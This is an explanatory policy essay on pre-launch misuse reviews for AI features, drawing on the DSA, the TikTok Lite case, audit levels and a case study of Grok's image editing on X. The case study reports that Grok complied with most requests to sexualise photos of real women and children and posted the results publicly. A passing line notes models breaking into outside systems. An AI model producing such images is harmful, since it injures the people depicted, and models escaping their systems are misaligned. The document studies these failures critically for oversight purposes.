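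Suppose an image editor handles 500,000 edits a day, and one in 10,000 produces a fake nude of a real person. That makes 50 such pictures a day. If the company takes six days to recognise the pattern and another four hours to withdraw the feature, users will make about 308 of these pictures, only 8 of them in the last four hours. Halving the withdrawal time would prevent about four pictures, while recognising the pattern in one day instead of six would prevent 250.

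Opening the feature to 1 percent of users would reduce the number of victims from 300 to about three. However, three victims are much less likely than 300 to produce a complaint that reaches the right person, so misuse could go unnoticed during the trial. A small release therefore needs people who look for misuse, for example by checking a sample of results every day.

A company should therefore take reversible steps first. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on October 23 that K3.1 Pro was available on the company's own servers and that the weights would follow by November 4. Until it released the weights, Moonshot could still decide to withhold them. This order is sensible for any model that will end up on other people's machines. It is more convincing if the developer also says in advance what discovery would make it withhold the weights.

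### A release plan for the voice cloner

The invented voice cloner can use most of these choices. The committee could approve it in three stages:

1. **Speech clinics.** Clinicians apply on behalf of patients, confirm that the patient agrees and send in old recordings. The number of users is small and the company knows who they are.
2. **The first 3,000 voices from ordinary accounts.** Each speaker reads a consent sentence aloud. The app refuses sexual audio, and staff read every text before it releases the recording.
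3. **Everyone.** The consent check and the refusals stay. The company adds a list of politicians' voices that the app will not copy, marks every recording so that it can trace it, and continues to check a sample.

The plan does not cap the length of recordings, because a cap would annoy authors narrating their books and would not stop a fraudster, who needs only a few sentences. The hidden mark is meant to help a head teacher who wants to know whether a recording of a colleague is real, and it works only if the company answers such questions quickly. It will not help a grandmother during a fraudulent phone call.

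Before the second stage begins, the committee should write down which results would allow the third stage and which would send the feature back to the clinics. It might accept no more than two fraudulent texts among the 3,000 voices, and require that nobody get past the consent check with another person's voice. The same limits should apply after the full launch. If the feature breaches them, the owner of a hosted voice cloner can return it to the clinics the same afternoon, whereas OpenAI could only widen the release of GPT-2.

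## Making review compulsory and checking that it was done

The voice cloner's release plan does little good if the company can abandon it when a rival launches first. Someone outside the product team, and preferably outside the company, needs the power to require a review and a way to check later whether it happened. In American biology, the agency funding the research usually has both, but privately funded research can escape this oversight.

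### The horsepox experiment

In January 2018 the journal PLOS ONE published a paper describing how researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada and their colleagues had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that probably no longer exists in nature. The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox itself.

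US dual-use policy did not apply, because the project took place in Canada without American federal money. Although recreating an extinct agent was one of the policy's seven listed effects, horsepox was not one of its 15 listed agents, so the policy would not have covered the project even with a federal grant.

The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. It has no list of agents, and a university that takes federal life-science funds must check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Once a year, the university must also tell its main federal funder about any privately funded work that might qualify. But a yearly report can arrive after an experiment is over. And the policy prohibits only federal funding for dangerous work, so the university could still do the work with a company's money.

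A company laboratory that takes no federal funds does not have to report anything, and oversight of its work is voluntary. The U.S. Government warns that going without oversight may affect the laboratory's later eligibility for federal funding and contracts, but that matters only to a company that wants them.

### Attestations that someone can audit

For federally funded research, the policy requires the institution to attest that the researcher's own attestation is correct, and an official designated by the institution to certify that the application is truthful. The funding agency then sends the researchers' attestations, including negative ones, to the national review body and the White House budget office. Each year the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of the negative attestations.

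AI companies should copy the practice of collecting negative answers, which had no equivalent in P3CO. A "yes" leads to a review, so others see it, but a wrong "no" normally leaves no trace. If companies record a name and date with every "no", an auditor can look for reviews that should have happened but did not.

A deliberately false "no" can cost the researcher and the institution their current federal funding and make them ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years. Agencies also have until January 16, 2027 to add wording to new grants stating that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording links a false attestation to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and gives a share to a whistleblower who sues on its behalf. A laboratory technician who knows the truth therefore has a reason to come forward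 even if no auditor visits.

The audits may be weaker than they sound, because the words "may" and "up to" would allow the review body to audit nothing. The penalties are too strict, because they can also apply to researchers who fail to recognise and report a dangerous result that nobody anticipated. Someone who realises late that a "no" was wrong may then keep quiet. A company would do better to punish concealment and let teams correct honest mistakes without penalty.

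Random audits take a software company little staff time. Suppose its product teams answer "no" to all the trigger questions for 2,000 launches a year, and 20 of those launches should have had a review. An audit of 25 percent would cover 500 launches and include about five of the 20. At half an hour per launch, it would take one person about six weeks. An audit of 5 percent would include one of the 20 on average, but would have a 36 percent chance of including none. In that case, the company might conclude that its teams always answered correctly.

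Even the larger audit would miss about 15 of the 20. Its main use is to show which teams or questions produce the errors, so that someone can recheck similar launches. Before release, the company should also check every "no" for launches that involve real people's pictures or voices.

### Substitutes for the grant

For an AI company, a large customer could take the place of the funding agency. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. A contract could also require the supplier to attest that it assessed each new feature for misuse. A false attestation to the US government could expose the supplier to liability under the False Claims Act, as it can in biology.

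But customers mostly care about what they are buying. A hospital that buys software to transcribe doctors' notes has little reason to ask about the supplier's image editor. The 2026 policy avoids this problem by covering all life-science research at a funded institution, and a government contract could similarly cover all of a supplier's launches. Such a contract would still not affect a company that sells only to consumers.

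Insurers could charge companies more if they skip reviews. But Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harm from AI because the risks are new and hard to estimate. Insurance also works best for harm that leads to a claim, and someone whose voice was copied cannot easily make a claim if she does not know which app copied it.

A law can cover a free consumer feature whether or not the company has grants, government contracts or insurance. The EU already has a law that requires some companies to assess a feature before launching it.

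### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, the largest platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include foreseeable harm to human dignity, private life and the rights of children, so a tool that makes fake nudes of classmates fits that description well. The duty applies whether or not the function uses AI or a new model.

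The duty covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 percent of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). It therefore applies to an image editor inside a large social network, but not to the same editor sold as a separate app by a small company, or to the invented voice cloner. The size limit spares small firms the burden of review but does not protect the people their products harm.

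After an assessment, the platform must promptly report the results to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to the regulator in the country where the platform is based. PPC Land's *systemic risk* adds that platforms must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request. Those documents may matter more than the report, because a regulator would look there for failed tests and objections from staff. The law also requires platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

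The weak point is again the trigger, because the company decides whether a new function is likely to have a "critical impact", a term the DSA does not define. If the company decides it is not likely to, it does not have to send anyone a report before the launch.

### The TikTok Lite case

TikTok tested this weak point in April 2024, when it launched TikTok Lite, an app with a rewards programme for adults, in France and Spain. Users earned points by watching and liking videos, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. They could exchange the points for gift cards or for virtual coins to give to creators. The programme was the first test of whether the Commission could enforce the duty to assess a feature before launch, although it involved no generative AI.

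*European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) reports that on April 17 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment. The Commission also asked for details of the company's safeguards by April 26. TikTok did not send the assessment in time, and on April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it might suspend the programme. According to EUbusiness, it also issued a formal decision requiring TikTok to reply. TikTok suspended the programme on April 24.

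According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2024), a summary of its final decision, TikTok said in its defence that it had made a preliminary analysis and concluded that the programme should not have a critical impact. It therefore believed that the law did not require a full assessment. In *Document related to the COMMISSION DECISION of 5.8.2024 Tik Tok*, a citizen's request to see the analysis, Mateescu (2025) quotes TikTok's title for it from the decision, "Critical Impact Risk Assessment". TikTok had dated it March 31, 2024.

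The Commission's preliminary view was that TikTok had reached the wrong answer. The programme combined several ways of keeping people in the app, and the Commission thought this combination was likely to have a critical impact on addictive use. It also suspected that none of TikTok's safeguards was adequate.

In July TikTok offered to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. It did not admit breaking the law. The Commission made both promises binding on August 5, 105 days after opening the case. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), this was the first case the Commission had closed under the DSA, and breaking either promise could lead to fines.

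The programme was offline within a week of the first demand, which is quick for a regulator, and it never reached users in the other EU countries. But the Commission stepped in only after the launch, and because it accepted TikTok's promises, it never ruled on whether the company had broken the law. "Critical impact" therefore remains nearly as vague as "reasonably anticipated" was in P3CO. The case did produce one useful example, since the Commission now considers that any TikTok feature that directly rewards regular or prolonged use may have a critical impact. TikTok must assess any such feature and report to the Commission before launching it.

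TikTok described France and Spain as trial markets, but the Commission still expected an assessment before the launch there. A platform that releases a risky feature in stages should therefore finish its assessment before the first stage that includes EU users. The 24-hour deadline is a good test of whether a company did its review before launch, because a finished document takes minutes to send. A company that misses the deadline may still have a document, as TikTok's dated analysis shows, but the delay is a good reason to ask when it was written.

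The DSA would be stronger if platforms had to send regulators their negative answers too, as American funding agencies must send theirs to the review body. TikTok's analysis of March 31 would then have reached the Commission before the app reached users. To avoid thousands of reports about trivial changes, the rule could apply only when a platform has gone as far as writing a preliminary assessment. (Some platforms might respond by writing fewer of them, so regulators would also need to check a random sample of launches.)

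### Which rules reach a feature

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 imposes a similar duty with a lower threshold. Before making a "significant change" to the design or operation of a service, the company must assess how the change would affect the risk of illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it must also assess the risk of content that could harm them. The duty applies to services of any size with links to the UK, if they are search services or let users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

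"Significant" is a lower threshold than "critical", so the British law should apply to more launches. But as Parliament passed it, the Act did not cover chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share anything with each other, or photo editors that only save pictures to the user's phone.

The EU AI Act mostly regulates at levels other than the individual feature. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A company that builds a new feature on an old model does not automatically have to repeat those tests. The new ban on sexual deepfakes does apply to features, including those of small companies, but it requires safeguards, not a documented review of everything a feature could do. Still, a company would find it hard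 to show that its safeguards were adequate without having tested them.

American rules apply less directly to individual features. Brundage and colleagues compare California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models, with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They find that the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, while the state laws cover it only partly.

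At the federal level, the newest commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology companies signed in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary, with four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the first deadlines, which the White House announced on December 3. By December 31, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX should each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

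The auditors have no set date to finish. The controls also serve a different purpose from a misuse review. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they are meant "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a reasonable priority after a year in which several companies' models broke into outside systems, but an auditor could check the controls thoroughly without examining how people might misuse an image editor.

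| Rule | Who must comply | Main level | Review before a feature launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 34 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Feature | Yes, if a "critical impact" is likely |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search services and services where users share content | Feature | Yes, before a "significant change" |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Model | Not automatically |
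| EU AI Act, sexual deepfake ban | Companies whose AI systems could produce the material | Feature | Not expressly, but safeguards must work |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies, voluntarily | Model and company | No |

A company can be subject to several of these rules at once. If Meta added an image editor to Instagram, it would need to consider the first four, and its Accord auditor might also look at the model. The maker of the voice cloner would have to deal mainly with the deepfake ban, because its app is small and gives users no way to share recordings with each other. None of the rules in the table would require the maker to review the app before launch for its use in frauds that rely on a copied voice.

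### What an outside audit can establish

The Accord does not specify how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues had proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by a third party with secure access to non-public information. The auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practice with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The costs below are the paper's very rough estimates.

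| Level | Time | Main evidence | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some internal documents and the company's word | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Deeper access, decision records and interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
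| 3. High | Years | Full access and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two levels were not yet feasible when they wrote.

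Anyone who wants to know whether a company reviewed a launch should look for a level 2 audit. At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so a well-written policy that nobody follows could pass. At level 2, they read release checklists and records of decisions, repeat some of the company's tests, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. In one of the paper's examples, level 2 auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

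Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company may submit its safest system while a riskier one is available elsewhere. An audit can also go out of date when someone changes a filter, gives a model a new tool or sends some users to a different model. These are good reasons to look beyond the model and to review features too. But an audit of a whole company may show only that the company has a review process. Auditors should also choose ten or twenty recent launches themselves and follow each one from the first trigger question to the final decision.

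The proposal leaves out companies that only build products on other developers' models, although it acknowledges that such products need their own assessments. Even a level 1 audit, at $300,000 or more, would be too expensive for many small app makers. It would be more realistic for them to have an outside specialist spend a few days checking the records of one launch.

Paying for audits is a harder problem. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and to Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators had left too much of the certification to the manufacturer. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, audit firms not to depend on any one client, and people to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. They also called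 for progress towards ways of paying auditors independently of the audited company by the end of 2026, when the Accord's signatories are due to hire their own auditors.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain work if companies adopted the proposal. This is a reason for a public body to supervise the auditors, which the paper also recommends. It doesn't make the argument wrong, since the people who know how to audit AI tend to be those who do it.

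### Monitoring after launch

Even a good audit describes the product only as it was on the day of the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it changes. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. Events such as a release or a serious incident would each trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including settings and users' behaviour. Each certificate would state the model version, safeguards and form of release it covers, and would lapse if any of them changed materially.

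For a feature, the launch committee's list of likely misuses determines what to monitor. Five kinds of evidence are useful for most products:

- **Complaints from people who don't use the product.** The victim of a fake nude may have no account, so the reporting form should not require one.
- **A random sample of results**, which shows how common misuse is compared with the forecast.
- **Users who keep trying after a refusal.** Their persistence reveals intent that a single request may not.
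- **Public discussion of ways around the safeguards.** If a trick is spreading, the test results from before launch no longer apply.
- **Changes in the audience.** A tool built for authors may become popular in schools.

The company should decide before launch how it will respond to each possible finding, because a team with a successful product will be reluctant to look for reasons to pause it. The 2026 biology policy takes this approach, with yearly checks and a duty to halt and report. The table adapts it to an AI feature, with suggested deadlines.

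| What happens | What the company does | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| A credible report of serious misuse | Sends it to the reviewers, who can pause the feature | One day |
| Misuse exceeds the limit set before launch | Returns to the previous stage of release | The same day |
| Someone wants to loosen a filter, replace the model or add sharing | Repeats the tests that the change could affect | Before the change goes live |
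| A way around a safeguard becomes widely known | Tests it and repairs the safeguard, or restricts the feature | Two days |
| A similar product suffers a new kind of misuse | Checks whether its own feature allows it | One week |
| A year passes without any of these | Reviews the feature again, with at least one new reviewer | Within a month |

At least one person on duty, including at weekends, needs the authority to switch the feature off without waiting for the committee. Problems can come to light outside the working week, as when OpenAI noticed a problem with its GPT-4o update on a Sunday. If people are using a feature to humiliate classmates, it should not stay online until the committee meets on Monday.

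The hardest changes to catch are small ones that add up. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to make an audit out of date. Suppose an image editor's filter lets through 0.2 percent of requests for fake nudes, and the company adjusts it once a month to block fewer harmless pictures. If each adjustment raises the failure rate by a tenth, no single one looks serious, but after a year the rate is 0.63 percent, more than three times what the reviewers approved. Comparing each version only with the previous one would not reveal this. The company should also compare it with the last version that had a full review, and reopen the review when the total change exceeds a set limit. A limit of 50 percent would reopen the review at the fifth adjustment.

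## A review of one launch: Grok's image editing on X

In the last days of December 2025, people on the social network X flooded its chatbot, Grok, with requests to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures, and Grok posted the results publicly. Elon Musk's company xAI made Grok and owned X. Journalists, researchers and regulators have since uncovered enough about the launch to check it against each step of a review, although some of the most important facts are still known only inside the two companies.

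### The launch and the reaction

- August 2024: Grok gained new image-generation features, which produced violent, explicit and non-consensual sexual pictures, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication.
- February 2025: Musk invited users to "post your best unhinged NSFW Grok post". (NSFW means "not safe for work", usually because of sexual content.)
- Spring 2025: Users were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, quote one worker's estimate that it complied about 90 percent of the time.
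- By September 2025: xAI had released a "Spicy" mode for making adult videos.
- December 2025: xAI merged its editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could use them. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives December 29 as the launch date.
- December 31: Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared.
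- January 8 or 9, 2026 (reports differ): X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users.
- January 14: X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, governments in countries including the UK, France, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines opened investigations, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. The publicity also brought in users. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December.

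### Three counts of the pictures

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X in the first eleven days, and used an AI tool to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled pictures, or 65 percent, were sexualised, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, including some 23,000 of children.

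For a random sample of this size, the 95 percent margin of error on the total of 3 million pictures is about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on far fewer cases, so its range is proportionally wider, roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins account only for chance, not for any mistakes by the AI tool.

The definition of a sexualized image matters much more here than the margin of error. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit material. It did not look at the requests behind the pictures. The 3 million therefore include images of invented people and of people who had asked for a picture of themselves, so the figure is not a count of victims.

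Two other groups made their own counts. For The New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used two AI models to analyse 525,000 pictures and checked some of the results by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million pictures Grok posted in nine days, or 41 percent, were sexualised pictures of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 percent of more than 20,000 pictures showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 percent of those showed women. Women in minimal clothing therefore appeared in about 43 percent of all the pictures it analysed, close to the newspaper's 41 percent.

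This agreement between estimates is useful because Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. Someone who distrusts the CCDH would still have to account for the newspaper's lower estimate of 1.8 million.

### What a reviewer could have known on December 28

It is fair to judge the launch only by what a reviewer could have known beforehand. By the day before, a reviewer had both grounds for foreseeing the misuse. It followed directly from what the tool did, and people had already misused similar tools in exactly this way.

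Specialised "nudification" apps, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, had existed for years. Conger and colleagues note that one website for fake sexual videos held 43,000 of them, showing 3,800 people, at its peak in 2023. In January 2024, fake sexual pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X itself, and one post had more than 47 million views before it was taken down. Other companies had already restricted their products because of this risk. OpenAI, for example, had launched Sora 2 without letting users upload photographs of people.

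Grok's own record was even more specific. In June 2025 a post on X about Grok undressing women got more than 27 million views. Later that year, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, Musk conceded that it could be "too compliant to user prompts", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* (2025) reported in September that xAI workers had repeatedly come across child sexual abuse material and had instructions to isolate it so it would not influence future training.

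All of this was public. A reviewer could also have looked at a few hundred of the pictures Grok was already posting, which would have taken an afternoon and required no permission.

The scale was much harder to predict. Grok posted 311,762 pictures in the nine days before Musk's posts of December 31 and about fourteen times as many in the next nine. A reviewer could hardly have forecast that the company's owner would help start the craze. But even a tenth of the newspaper's estimate, 180,000 sexualised pictures of women in nine days, would have been more than enough reason to hold the launch.

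### The trigger and the reviewers

We don't know whether X or xAI had any rule for deciding which launches needed a misuse review. The answer to at least three of the five questions suggested earlier for product teams would clearly have been "yes", because the launch gave the editing tools to everyone with an account, let them edit pictures of people who had not agreed, and put the results on a social network. The answer to the question about loosened safeguards was probably also "yes", because Siddiqui and colleagues report that xAI had been relaxing its limits on sexual material since the spring. Only the question about new capabilities is debatable, since Grok could already edit photographs.

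Much more is known about the people who might have carried out a review, mostly from anonymous former employees. Two told the Post that xAI's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

That number is alarming, but the team may never have been responsible for edited photographs. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior leaders oversaw product safety and the model's behaviour, and X had its own safety teams. But three of those leaders announced in early December that they were leaving, so the launch came just as xAI was losing the people best placed to question it.

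According to two people, X's safety staff repeatedly warned management in meetings and messages that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities. The staff also found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. If this is accurate, the reviewers identified the right misuse but had no power to do anything about it. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update were in a similar position, though their concern was a slightly odd tone rather than illegal material.

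Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company in California. His lawsuit alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, before he could give its leaders a planned presentation on safety problems. The allegations concern Grok's development in general, not the December launch.

Three facts would settle most of the remaining questions: who approved merging the editing tools into X, whether anybody tested the tools on photographs of real people beforehand, and whether the safety staff's warnings reached the person who made the decision.

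### Three risk reports without Grok

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes a forthcoming study of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA. None of the reports mentioned Grok, although X had built the chatbot into its platform.

An annual report cannot assess a function that does not exist yet, and a separate duty covers risky launches between reports. But Grok was making pictures on X long before December 2025, and people were publicly complaining about them by June of that year.

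Vergnolle also concludes that X could not lawfully leave the chatbot out, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's own service or a related system. This is one scholar's reading of the law, and the European Commission has not yet ruled on it. The reasoning is persuasive for the variant that caused the trouble, which replied to X users from an X account and posted its pictures on X.

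The reports show a second weakness. One of them calls child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rates its spread on X as a "low risk item", on the grounds that X has the risk under control. A low rating might have been defensible for images the authorities already know about, because X finds those by matching them against a database. But a newly edited photograph is not in any database, as one of the Post's sources pointed out. The launch therefore undermined the control that the low rating probably depended on, and someone needed to redo the assessment.

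Outsiders had few other ways to check. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that non-consensual sexual images on the platform go well beyond those Grok made, and that X blocked the group's research into them.

### Benefits and safeguards

The annual reports and press accounts give no sign that X or xAI weighed the benefits of the editing tools against the harm to the people in the photographs. The former employees describe pressure for growth. Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. On January 6, at the height of the craze, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the pictures.

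A reviewer should have compared the feature with a safer version of it. X announced such a version on January 14, sixteen days after the launch, when it said Grok would refuse to put real people into revealing clothing. Most harmless uses of an image editor remain possible under that restriction. A swimwear shop or someone retouching a holiday photograph might miss the function, but sparing them that loss doesn't come close to justifying what happened in those sixteen days.

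The safeguards X added fell short. Limiting the tool to subscribers substantially reduced the number of pictures, but paying users could still make them, and critics accused the company of charging for abuse. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's account on X largely ignored requests for bikinis after January 14 but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X had also promised the block only "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". Siddiqui and colleagues found that people in the United States could still make such pictures in the separate Grok app.

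X was also slow to remove existing pictures. Twenty-nine of the 101 sexualised pictures of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly available in X posts on January 15.

The misuse was easy to notice because Grok posted its pictures publicly. AI Forensics released its findings on January 5, and X first limited access three or four days later. The CCDH estimated that Grok was posting about 270,000 sexualised pictures on an average day. At that rate, a three-day delay allowed roughly 800,000 more. One person on duty with the authority to switch the tool off could have prevented most of them.

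### The companies' replies

X and xAI did not answer detailed questions from the Post or requests for comment from The New York Times. Their public statements put responsibility mainly on users. In early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X passed this statement on to the BBC, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company later said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content.

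Punishing users is reasonable, but it happens after the harm and requires the company to find them. It also doesn't address the company's own role, because Grok made each picture and posted it from its own account.

Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement is compatible with the CCDH's count of images of children, which includes pictures of them in swimwear and underwear. However, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the separate Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

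Musk added that Grok refuses to make anything illegal, and that any exceptions come from "adversarial hacking", which the company fixes immediately. If the worker's estimate of 90 percent compliance was even roughly right, hacking cannot explain most of the pictures. The principle of obeying local law is also hard to apply, because whether a picture is legal often depends on whether the person in it agreed, which Grok had no way to determine.

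### The European Commission's case

On January 26, 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining two things:

1. Did X properly assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to people's physical and mental well-being?
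2. Did X carry out a separate risk assessment of the functions likely to have a critical impact, and send the Commission the report, before deploying them?

The second question is the same one the Commission put to TikTok about TikTok Lite. The Commission must know whether X sent a report, because it would have received it. Deciding whether X had to send one is harder. X could argue, as TikTok did, that it expected no critical impact, but that would be hard to argue after a year of complaints about Grok's pictures.

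The Commission had still not reached a decision when Vergnolle's article appeared on December 3, 2026, more than ten months after the case began. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, explains that the Commission can impose measures on X in the meantime if the platform does not change significantly, or accept commitments from X if it fixes the problems. The TikTok Lite case ended with commitments after 105 days, but other cases take far longer. Also on December 3, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of fraudulent advertisements, in proceedings that date from April 2024. The finding means that the Commission is willing to treat a poor assessment as a breach in itself.

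The Grok case is separate from an earlier case against X. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission fined X €120 million on December 5, 2025, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers access to public data. It was the first such decision under the DSA, and X launched the editing tools 24 days later. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved a compliance plan from X in July, but that plan concerns the earlier case and does not resolve the Grok case.

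### Britain, Ireland and Canada

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its own investigation on January 12 under the Online Safety Act. The Act requires a new risk assessment for a "significant change", and giving every user a tool to edit other people's photographs almost certainly counts as one. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October. The UK's data protection authority is separately looking into whether X considered the risks to people's data.

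Ireland's Data Protection Commission is asking whether X carried out a data protection impact assessment. EU privacy law requires one before a company uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. This requirement has no minimum number of users, so it could also apply to an image editor far too small for the DSA's rules on risk assessment.

Canada has gone furthest towards an official answer. On June 11 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), who has powers of investigation, found that X Corp. and xAI had broken federal privacy law and had released Grok's image tool to the public "without proper safeguards or sufficient consideration of potential privacy harms". This wording could mean that the companies assessed those harms poorly or that they did not assess them at all.

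The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they had adequate protections, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. xAI agreed to some but not all of the recommendations, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, sees the case as a warning that other AI developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

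### The EU ban on nudification tools

The AI Act's ban on sexual deepfakes, which took effect on December 2, 2026, requires companies to have adequate safeguards. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

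Had the ban existed a year earlier, it would have been a good reason to hold the Grok launch, but it covers less than people might expect. Faisal reports that, for adults, it applies to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. An edit that replaces a woman's clothes with an ordinary bikini may fall outside the ban, and many of the pictures the CCDH counted were of that kind.

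Early enforcement seems incomplete, though one day is too short to judge the law. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that a day after the ban began, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). Apple's and Google's responses will be an important test because, as Engadget noted, in January they kept Grok in their app stores while excluding similar tools from other developers.

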